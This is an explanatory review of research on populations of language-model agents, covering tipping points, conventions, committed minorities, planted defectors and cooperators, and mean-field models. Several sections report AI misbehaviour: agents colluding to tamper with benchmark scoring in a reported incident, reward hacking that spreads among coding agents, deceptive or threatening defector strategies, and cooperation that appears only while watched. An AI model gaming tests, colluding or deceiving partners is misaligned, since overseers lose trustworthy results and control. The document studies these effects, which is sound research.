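In most of these games, a group does well if all its members cooperate. But when a resource has room for only some of them, identical behaviour can cause the group to fail. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. If too many try to use it, the system overloads, and those who held back win the round.

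The agents ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models, which are tiny by current standards. Each model read a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. A program used the prediction to calculate the chance that there would be room. It then applied the agent's disposition, a number d between 0 and 1, to set the chance that the agent would try:

P(try) = d × P(room) + (1 − d) × (1 − P(room)).

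If the model predicts an 80% chance that there is room, an agent with d = 1 tries 80% of the time and an agent with d = 0 tries 20% of the time. In some versions, the dispositions changed with experience, and in one, another program grouped agents with similar dispositions into factions.

With room for fewer than four agents, overload was lowest in the simplest version, where each agent flipped a coin weighted so that average demand equalled the capacity. It was highest when the agents learned from experience and all ran on the same model, because they could all move together. Learning agents on different models fell in between. With room for four or more, the learning agents on different models did best, with overload close to zero.

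Johnson attributes the reversal to the size of the factions. The seven agents typically split into two opposing factions of three, plus one loner. A faction of three overloads a system with room for two, but one faction and the loner fit in a system with room for four. In groups of 7, 11 and 15, the reversal came when capacity was about half the number of agents.

Factions reduced overload when space was scarce because they prevented all seven agents from acting together. With room for two agents, the reduction was 11.9 percentage points. With room for only one, the version with factions still overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, whereas the binomial formula gives about 26% for the coin-flippers. When space was plentiful, factions made overload slightly worse.

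Among agents that learned, those on different models overloaded the system less than identical ones did. Johnson concludes that model diversity increases overload when resources are scarce, but this holds only in comparison with the coin-flippers, and the experimenter had already matched their chance of trying to the capacity. In this system, individual variation and model diversity both help when they stop agents from acting together, and do harm when agents form blocs larger than the capacity.

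The study recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations give all the cars identical, cheap software. The coin-flip result supports this only if the software makes each car try to charge about two times in seven, independently of the others. Identical cars that learn from the same record of past demand would resemble the version that did worst.

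## Experiments that plant defectors or stubborn minorities

When many agents in a population misbehave, they may have influenced one another or been inclined to misbehave from the start. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, which led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board they used unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have changed the agents' conduct less than it seems.

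Researchers can separate the two explanations by scripting the behaviour of some agents. A planted agent follows its script whatever the others do, so its behaviour can't be a response to theirs. If researchers run the same game with and without it, any difference in the other agents' behaviour, beyond chance, comes from the planted agent. These experiments don't show how often such an agent would appear on its own. They also don't control the behaviour of agents that start copying others, so comparing agents with good and bad neighbours is still only observational.

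### Agreement without a leader

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game to study how a convention forms and what it takes to overturn one. They ran separate populations of 24 agents on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paired agents each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each prompt listed the agent's last five interactions and gave the letters in a new random order, so that position would not favor any letter. It described a two-player game and did not mention a larger population.

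Every model's populations came to agree on a single letter, although each agent had reason to agree only with its current partner. Three of the models' populations agreed by round 15, and Llama 2's took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and populations choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents also preferred. But a population can favour a letter even when its members start out neutral. Ashery and colleagues tested this with two letters, Q and M. The second column of the table shows how often agents with an empty memory picked M, and the last two show how many stubborn agents it took to replace each letter once everyone was using it.

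| Model | First choice was M | Runs that settled on M (of 40) | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. After two mismatches, it favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played the letters in the opposite order returned to Q only 45% of the time. A test of first choices would miss this preference, but it tilts the whole population towards M as play goes on. A version of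 Llama 3.1 without assistant training also developed a preference after one interaction, so assistant training can't be the only cause.

The evidence is weaker for Claude. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and Claude's populations gave up one letter as easily as the other.

A population can also reverse its members' initial leaning. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that a single Llama 3.1 agent choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" prefers "straight", while populations of six or more agents lean towards "gay".

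### How many stubborn agents it takes

A committed minority keeps to one choice whatever the others do. To measure how large it has to be to overturn a convention, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter and then planted agents that always played the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches again. When the minority was too small, the population remained split.

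The share of planted agents needed to change a population's convention ranged from zero to two-thirds, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q drifted to M without any planted agents. But the models did not all play under the same conditions. The lowest nonzero share, 2%, comes from Llama 3, whose agents remembered three interactions instead of five and played in a population twice as large. Ashery and colleagues also ran only three trials for that model, compared with ten for the others.

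The closest human experiment is in Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They randomly assigned 194 people to ten online groups of 20 to 30. Within each group, random pairs earned money for giving the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the experimenters began to push a different one.

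In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, 72% to 100% of players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between the new name failing and spreading.

Claude's 21% is numerically close to this human threshold, but the two studies define success differently. Centola and colleagues required only that more than half of the other players switch. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name and 72% of the other players use it, about a third of random pairs still fail to match, so the group would fail the 95% test used for the models. This stricter test should raise the models' threshold, but their shorter memories should lower it by making a convention easier to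 overturn, so it is unclear whether any of these models gives up a convention more readily than people do.

### One defector among four

A stubborn agent can ruin the group by itself in a common-pool resource game, whereas in a naming game it matters only if others follow it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) planted one uncooperative agent among four in GovSim, a game in which agents share a stock that regrows each month. They tested six kinds of behavior for the planted agent.

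- **Greed.** The agent takes more than its fair share.
- **Deception.** It promises restraint while planning to overuse the stock.
- **Threats.** It warns the others of worse damage if they oppose its demands.
- **Punishment.** It harvests heavily once someone else breaks a limit.
- **Moving first.** It takes a large amount early, so that the others have to accept less.
- **Panic.** It stocks up because it fears that the others will do so first.

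The table averages over the six kinds. In each cell, the first figure is for groups without a planted defector and the second for groups with one.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Months survived | Harvests above the sustainable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% → 20% | 12 → 6.0 | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% → 0% | 12 → 5.2 | 0% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% → 0% | 10 → 3.5 | 8% → 63% |
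| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% → 0% | 8 → 2.0 | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24% → 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 0% | 1 → 1.0 | 43% → 80% |

Groups without a defector were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although Kulshreshtha and colleagues' summary describes such groups as stable in general. Mistral 7B's groups failed in the first month with or without a defector. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, defectors that were greedy or moved first destroyed the stock fastest. Defectors that punished others destroyed it most slowly, because they held back until somebody broke the limit.

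These collapses don't show that defection is contagious. Without a defector, the GPT agents took 10 units each per month, and the stock could supply 50 in total. In one of the greedy plans, the defector takes 25 units a month. If the other three agents keep taking 10, the group takes 55, and under the usual GovSim rules the stock runs out in the fourth month even though nobody has copied the defector. The others could have saved the stock by cutting their harvests to 8 units each, which would have let the defector keep its gains.

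The overuse figures give a rough idea of what the other agents did. A defector that overharvested every month would account for one harvest in four, or 25%. GPT-5 mini's groups stayed below that, but GPT-4.1 mini's reached 34%, so some of the other agents in those groups must also have exceeded the sustainable level. They may have simply kept taking 10 units, which becomes too much once the stock has shrunk.

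### Planted cooperators

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted agents that always gave everything. Ten players, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a ten-round public goods game. Each token put in the pot returned 0.3 tokens to every player, and players carried their wealth from round to round. Each group had zero, one or two planted cooperators. Agents in some groups saw what each player had given, while agents in others saw only the average.

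Without planted cooperators, contributions typically started at about 55% of a player's wealth and then declined. The baseline decline, estimated with a statistical model, was 3.1 percentage points per round. One planted cooperator almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of 1.2 points per round. Making individual contributions public slowed the decline about as much as one planted cooperator did.

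Hu and colleagues tested whether the agents' dispositions had changed by adding an eleventh round with "9 new strangers", no planted cooperators and no record of play. Each agent kept only a short summary of its beliefs. The number of cooperators an agent had previously played with made no significant difference to how much it gave, and the choice of model mattered most. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini remained generous, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

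The agents' cooperation didn't carry over to a new setting, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a norm. But a model's parameters don't change during a game, so only the summary could have carried a new disposition into the last round. A conditional cooperator might also reasonably give less to strangers it will never meet again. The study had no human comparison group.

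GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. After public games with two planted cooperators, it gave about 2 tokens more in the final round than expected from the other conditions. Hu and colleagues interpret its generosity in those games as a show that ended when it was no longer being watched, but this is the only condition in which some of that generosity persisted. The result comes from six games and is one of many combinations they tested, so it may be due to chance.

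They also argue that planted cooperators made the other agents less willing to give. Every agent predicted the average contribution of the rest of the group. With two cooperators present, predictions were 5.0 points lower relative to the true average, and contributions were 4.1 points lower relative to the predictions. However, a combined shortfall of about this size would appear even if the other agents gave as much as before. If the eight ordinary agents still give 60% each and the two cooperators give 100%, each ordinary agent faces an average of 69% from the other nine and falls 9 points short of it.

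### Cheating that passes between teammates

The same design works outside economic games. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by tailoring its code to the test, which its instructions forbade. Agents in teams saw a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

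A task of this kind only partly resembles an economic game. A program scores each agent's choice, and agents can see what others chose before them, but an agent's score doesn't depend on what its teammates do. An agent doesn't lose points when a teammate cheats or earn points by matching a teammate's choice, so the task poses no social dilemma or coordination problem. The agents affect one another only through information. The closest human parallel is research showing that people break a rule more often when they see signs that others have broken it. In this task, the instruction is the rule (an injunctive norm), and the record of earlier choices shows whether others follow it (a descriptive norm).

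In teams without planted agents, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because some problems lead to more cheating than others. Planting the cheat rules out that explanation. The table shows how often agents cheated when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
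|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This may not hold for other Claude models or tasks. Vaid cites *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

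An accepted cheat might show agents that cheating is allowed or show them how to pass, and there is evidence for both. Luna agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, and in 4 of 68 when not told this. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal, which suggests that they also used it to learn how to pass.

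Catching the cheat may not be enough to prevent more cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. In earlier teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any submissions. It is hard to say how much seeing a rejected cheat added to the cheating, because there was no matching group that never saw one.

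Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a second problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70% compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. As with the planted cooperators, most of the influence disappeared when the history was removed.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent. It was 12% at the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

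That rise can't all be attributed to the single planted cheater. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no network without one for comparison. Honest failures alone can evidently lead some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

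Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. When the record of six teammates contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

### Why no single percentage holds

A threshold of a quarter fairly summarizes the results from Centola and colleagues' groups, but they warn against treating it as universal. In other experiments, a single agent in 256 was enough to start some cheating, and one in ten almost stopped a decline in contributions. Theoretical models have no common threshold either. In *The emergence of consensus* (2018), Baronchelli describes a simple model of copying in which one committed agent can win over everyone.

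One reason is that the games reward different things. An agent that switches to a new name too early loses points until enough others have switched, so a small minority has little influence. But an agent gains by copying a cheat whatever the others do, so one example can be enough. In the shared lake, the defector's own harvest causes the damage. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied people who had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. The tipping point in such a setting depends on those incentives as well as on the number of dissenters.

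Even within the naming game, the threshold varies widely. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using tables of each model's choice probabilities. The agents chose between two words, and the researchers tested 11 word pairs. The table shows the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention when they were placed at random. The preferred word is the one a population tends to settle on when any agent can meet any other.

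| Model | Preferred word, everyone meets | Preferred word, four neighbours each | Other word, everyone meets | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Fixed neighbours made most conventions easier to overturn but Llama's preferred words harder to displace. The threshold for overturning a convention depended even more on where the committed agents were in the network. In a network where a few agents had many connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

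The threshold also depends on how many past meetings players remember. Suppose that 20% of the population is committed to a new name, and that each player uses the name it saw in most of the meetings it remembers. A player that remembers three meetings will have seen the new name in most of them about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a player that remembers 13. Centola and colleagues' model predicts a threshold of about 24% for large populations with a memory of 12, and a lower one for players that remember fewer than five meetings. They estimated that their participants drew on 9 to 13 past meetings, while Ashery and colleagues gave their agents three or five.

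In a simulation reported in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new behaviour did not spread when fewer than 19% of the population were committed to it, and spread quickly when more than 25% were. Between those levels, the outcome depended on how many of the rest of the population were inclined to explore.

How much the network matters may depend on the task. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that exchange opinions about factual claims. The connectivity of their network explained almost none of the variation in their final beliefs, which depended mainly on each model's bias when revising an opinion and on how the messages were worded.

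## The mathematics of tipping points in populations of language models

The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention differs so much between models that measured thresholds are a poor guide to untested cases. A theory can instead predict the threshold from the behaviour of a single agent. The researcher shows the agent a group in different states, for example with 10, 20 or 30 of its 50 members choosing one option, and records how often the agent picks each option. The researcher then fits a curve to these responses, assumes that every member of the group follows it, and calculates where the group will settle.

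### Conformity and bias

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study opinions. Each group had 50 agents running on the same model, and each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions and asked it which of the two to support. Agents had no memory, did not see their own previous opinion and received no reward for agreeing.

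A single number describes the state of the group:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N.

Here N is the number of agents in the group, and N_A and N_B are the numbers who support opinions A and B. The value of m ranges from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. If 15 agents support A and 35 support B, m = −0.4.

The researchers measured the probability P(m) that an agent picks A, for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Almost all the results fit one formula:

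P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. β measures conformity. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, whatever the others think, while an agent with a large β follows even a small majority. h measures bias. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m = −0.2, so a 60% majority for B cancels its preference for A. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others and with an outside field.

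### Where a group settles

If every agent picks A with probability P(m), the group moves towards a new value of m equal to 2P(m) − 1, which is tanh(β(m + h)). It stops moving, apart from random fluctuations, when

m = tanh(β(m + h)).

If β is 1 or less, this equation has one solution, and the group ends up there from any starting point. If β is larger than 1 and the bias is small, it has three solutions. The two outer solutions are stable, so a group at either one returns to it after a small disturbance. The middle solution is a tipping point, and a group on either side moves away from it.

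The table shows the solutions for β = 2, with m converted into the percentage of agents that support A, the opinion the agents favour.

| Bias h | Agent picks A in an evenly split group | Stable level for A | Tipping point | Stable level opposed to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 99% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 99% | 29% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 99% | None | None |

With a bias of 0.1, a group that starts with 45% of its agents on A therefore ends with nearly all of them on A, while a group that starts with 35% on A ends with nearly all of them on B.

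As the bias grows, the tipping point and the opposed stable level approach each other until they merge and disappear. At that moment, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) only just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − m²), which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this into the equilibrium condition gives the largest bias at which the opposed state can survive:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

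where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the first term is 0.707 and the second is 0.441, so h_c is about 0.27. The limit is about 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3, so stronger conformity lets a group hold out against a stronger bias.

An agent with a bias of 0.27 and β = 2 picks A 74% of the time when the group is evenly split, yet just below the limit, a group of such agents can remain on B. Physicists call such a state metastable: it lasts a long time even though the agents' own leanings favour another. In a finite group, an unusual run of choices will eventually end it, but the expected wait grows quickly with group size. Close to the limit, the group also recovers more slowly from disturbances.

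### Tests of the boundary

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to conform less and had fewer such pairs. All the models answered with little or no reasoning, so the shares may differ for agents that reason more.

One of Gemma's metastable pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on the first. When 70% of the agents started on the second, some runs ended there, and when 90% did, almost all runs ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma's groups always returned to renewable energy.

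De Marzo and colleagues then tested the boundary on 20 random pairs per model. They ran ten simulations for each pair, starting with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured. Groups inside the predicted region tended to keep that opinion, and groups outside it switched to the favoured one. The researchers show this agreement in a plot but give no error rate.

The setup makes this success less surprising. The agents have no memory and see the whole group, so their choices can depend only on m, apart from the random names and the order of the list. The test confirms that the fitted curve is accurate and that 50 agents are enough for the theory to work, but not that the theory would hold if agents remembered past exchanges or saw only some of the others.

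Changing the prompt also moved the boundary. The S-shape persisted across five wordings, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be metastable under one wording and not under another.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opinion it would not reach from an even split. This is a narrow meaning of the word. The opinion pairs include "pizza" and "pasta", and people disagree about which side is right in many of the political pairs.

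### A group that stays tipped

Stubborn agents change the majority that the others see. If m_all is the average opinion of everyone, including the stubborn agents, the ordinary agents settle where

m = tanh(β(m_all + h)).

Suppose there are 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1, and almost all support A. By this equation, adding 14 agents that always support B leaves the group on A, but adding 15 moves it to B. If those 15 then leave, the group stays on B, because the bias of 0.1 toward A is below the limit of 0.27. Moving it back takes only six agents that always support A, since the bias helps them. With fewer such agents than these thresholds, or none, the group can be on either side depending on its past, which physicists call hysteresis.

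The groups in the experiments showed the same kind of memory, even though individual agents remembered nothing. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on "gender self-identification". The group switched and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. For "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", a pair outside the metastable region, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

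The researchers also gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents for all the models. The observed tipping points matched the predicted ones fairly well on average, and in some cases the group tipped when there were fewer than 10% as many stubborn agents as ordinary ones. The group had 50 steps to adjust after each change. If a step means one update by one agent, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent reconsidered only about once, which would exaggerate the group's apparent memory.

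### Agreement that comes from bias alone

A group can also agree when its members hardly influence one another. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid, showed each one the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and asked it to choose a state. The study tested three small open models and estimated conformity and bias separately.

Bias far outweighed conformity in all three. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the estimates imply that an agent with four neighbours on "no" would still choose "yes" about 94% of the time. Such a group becomes unanimous because its members share the same preference, and it has no second stable state. When De Nobili raised the temperature, agreement declined gradually, without a true tipping point.

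The two studies don't necessarily conflict. An agent that sees 49 opinions on a political issue has more reason to follow the others than one that sees only a "yes" or "no" from each of four neighbours. But only conformity creates a tipping point, and a researcher who knows just that a group has agreed can't tell whether conformity or another force produced the agreement.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

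In the naming game, agents' choices depend on what they remember of earlier meetings, so the theory needs more than one number to describe those choices. In a study published in final form in August 2026, Flint and colleagues gave agents a memory of up to five meetings. Two words allow 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities for each one and used them to simulate groups of up to tens of thousands of agents.

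In a check with Phi-4 and a shorter memory, the stored probabilities differed significantly from freely written answers in 4 of 64 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, it changes over time as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term represents agents that replace memory k after a new meeting, and the double sum represents agents that acquire it. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. If the first agent picks Q 80% of the time and the second picks M 60% of the time, the first agent has a 48% chance of leaving the meeting with the record "I said Q, my partner said M".

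This is a mean-field equation, meaning it assumes an infinitely large population in which any agent can meet any other. It has no randomness, so the starting point determines the outcome. But in a small group, a few early coincidences can fill every agent's memory with the same word.

In the simulations, the influence of chance fades. GPT-4o has almost no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents come to prefer "African".

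| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size depends on the model and the words. It was two agents for Llama 3.1 70B with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

In this example, interaction creates a bias in agents that start out neutral. It can also amplify an existing preference, as when groups of Llama agents chose between "American" and "Mexican", or reverse one, as when they chose between "straight" and "gay". The standard model of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. All four language models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o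 and Llama settled on "his".

The equation can also be used to test whether a convention would last once everyone used it, by adding a few agents with different memories and calculating whether their share shrinks or grows. In an earlier version of the study, Flint and colleagues report that agreement on either word was stable for all 11 word pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. With Llama, agreement on at least one word was unstable for nine pairs. This agrees with the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, in which Llama's less favoured words were the easiest to overturn. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and large Llama groups never agreed.

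Group size seems to have opposite effects in the two theories. Large naming-game groups reliably reach the word they favour, while De Marzo and colleagues found that larger groups are, if anything, slightly more likely to get stuck on an opinion they disfavour. Different starting points explain most of this contrast. Flint and colleagues' agents began with empty memories, whereas the opinion groups that got stuck began with a large majority on the disfavoured side. In both cases, a larger group's starting point more reliably determines where it ends up. The agents' bias also weakened as the list of opinions in the prompt grew, which made a disfavoured majority easier to sustain.

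### Groups with different members

Both theories assume that all agents are identical and that each interacts with all the others. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) relaxed these assumptions in about 10,000 simulated groups, most with 32 agents. Each agent had its own background or expertise and exchanged messages only with certain others, some labelled friendly and some unfriendly. The groups discussed mathematics problems and political statements.

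Another model fits a similar S-shaped curve but gives each agent its own bias and neighbours. It predicted an agent's next opinion on new questions with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a score where copying the agent's current opinion gives 50%. A version that used only the group's average opinion scored 54% to 74%. The full version also scored about 80% in a mixed group of 32 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents.

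The single number m therefore loses information when agents differ or have fixed neighbours. The approach still works, but it forecasts individual groups less well. Repeated runs with the same agents, network and question often ended differently, so El and colleagues compared the mix of outcomes across many groups instead of predicting each one.

### What a social dilemma would change

The opinion study has no payoffs, and the naming game rewards both partners for matching. An agent cannot gain at the others' expense in either setting, so a theory that works there may fail in a social dilemma.

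Groups that gradually shift towards whichever choice earns more have a tipping point in some games but not in others. In a stag hunt, each of two players chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. If a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt nothing, hunting the stag earns more only when the partner joins in more than 75% of the time, so the tipping point is 75%. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point because defecting always earns more, so cooperation falls from any starting level.

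The effect of planted cooperators depends on the game, according to *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026). In a stag hunt, enough of them push everyone else past the tipping point into cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation falls until only the planted agents cooperate.

The same holds for the standard public goods game. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), a large, well-mixed population ends in full defection when the multiplier is below the group size and in full cooperation when it is above. Both outcomes can be stable at once only if the benefits don't rise in proportion to the contributions.

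Repetition can also create a tipping point. Take Tewolde and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, doing the same earns an average of 10 points and always defecting earns 7. Against a constant defector, the two strategies earn 4 and 5 if a lone cooperator gets nothing. If q is the share of conditional cooperators, cooperating pays more when

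10q + 4(1 − q) > 7q + 5(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 25%. Knowing the payoffs of a single round is therefore not enough to tell whether a population can tip.

These calculations assume that agents respond to payoffs, but many language models don't do so consistently. A theory of their play would have to start from measured behaviour, as the opinion study does, and one curve would probably not be enough. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that an agent's response to its neighbours also depends on its own last move. If C(x) is the chance of cooperating again when a share x of the group has cooperated, and D(x) is the chance of cooperating after a defection, the share in the next round of a well-mixed group is

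x′ = x·C(x) + (1 − x)·D(x).

A tipping point exists if this curve crosses the line x′ = x from below. A known last round would complicate the theory further, because both curves could then change from round to round.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) provides some evidence that human groups can settle into lasting high or low cooperation. In public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, players tended to stay in either a low state, contributing about 4.1 lempiras on average, or a high state, contributing about 9.1. Villages were much more likely to end in the high state if over 60% of players contributed more than 5.75 lempiras early on.

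The study calls 5.75 lempiras a tipping point, but contributions below it tended to rise and those above it tended to fall. A tipping point in the sense used here would move contributions away from it. The reported drift could just mean that unusually high or low contributions are followed by more typical ones.

### A preregistered test in small economies

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested two theories with Claude Opus 4.8 and published the predictions and pass marks before running the experiments.

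The first theory concerns a betting market. Agents receive different clues about which of eight states is true, bet on the states, and share the pool according to how much they bet on the right one. The theory predicts that the difference between two agents' wealth growth rates equals the difference in how much information they have. The largest error was 0.046 nats (a unit of information), just within the limit of 0.05. The equality must hold if the model's stated probabilities are exactly right, so this mainly tests whether the model draws correct conclusions from its clues.

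A supporting prediction was that two agents with the same information would end with nearly equal wealth in at least four of five markets. They did so in only two, and one market could not be scored. Qian attributes the failure to all-in bets, where one unlucky round can ruin an agent for good. But neither agent was ruined in the two markets with unequal results, where the pair split their wealth 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5.

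The second theory is more relevant to tipping. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward grew towards position 12, where it was worth 12g points, and agents received a separate bonus of γ points only at position 0. They also earned a point for staying close to their neighbours. The theory predicts that the group's average distance from position 0 is proportional to Vg/γ, where V measures how spread out the agents are. A slightly larger bonus should therefore move the group slightly closer to position 0.

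The theory applies only if the agents stay spread out, and they didn't. Qian required a V of at least 5.31, but the highest value in 72 runs was 4.85 and the median was 0. None of the nine conditions met the requirement, so under the published rules the result was neither a pass nor a failure. Two earlier attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model also produced no usable test. In one, the agents scattered almost at random.

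Qian found an abrupt shift rather than a gradual one. When the bonus was larger than the highest competing reward, all 20 agents moved to position 0 in all 24 runs. When the bonus was smaller, the groups usually gathered at or near position 12. In each of the three conditions closest to the boundary, one run in eight went to position 0 instead. That run had the same random seed each time, so something fixed by the seed probably mattered more than chance in the model's answers.

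The evidence for a collective tipping point is weaker than Qian suggests in concluding that interventions in such populations either switch them to another stable state or do nothing. An agent that ignored everyone else and maximized its own earnings would also change position once the bonus exceeded the competing reward. The experiment tested no bonus between 80% and 200% of that reward, so it also can't show how sharp the change is.

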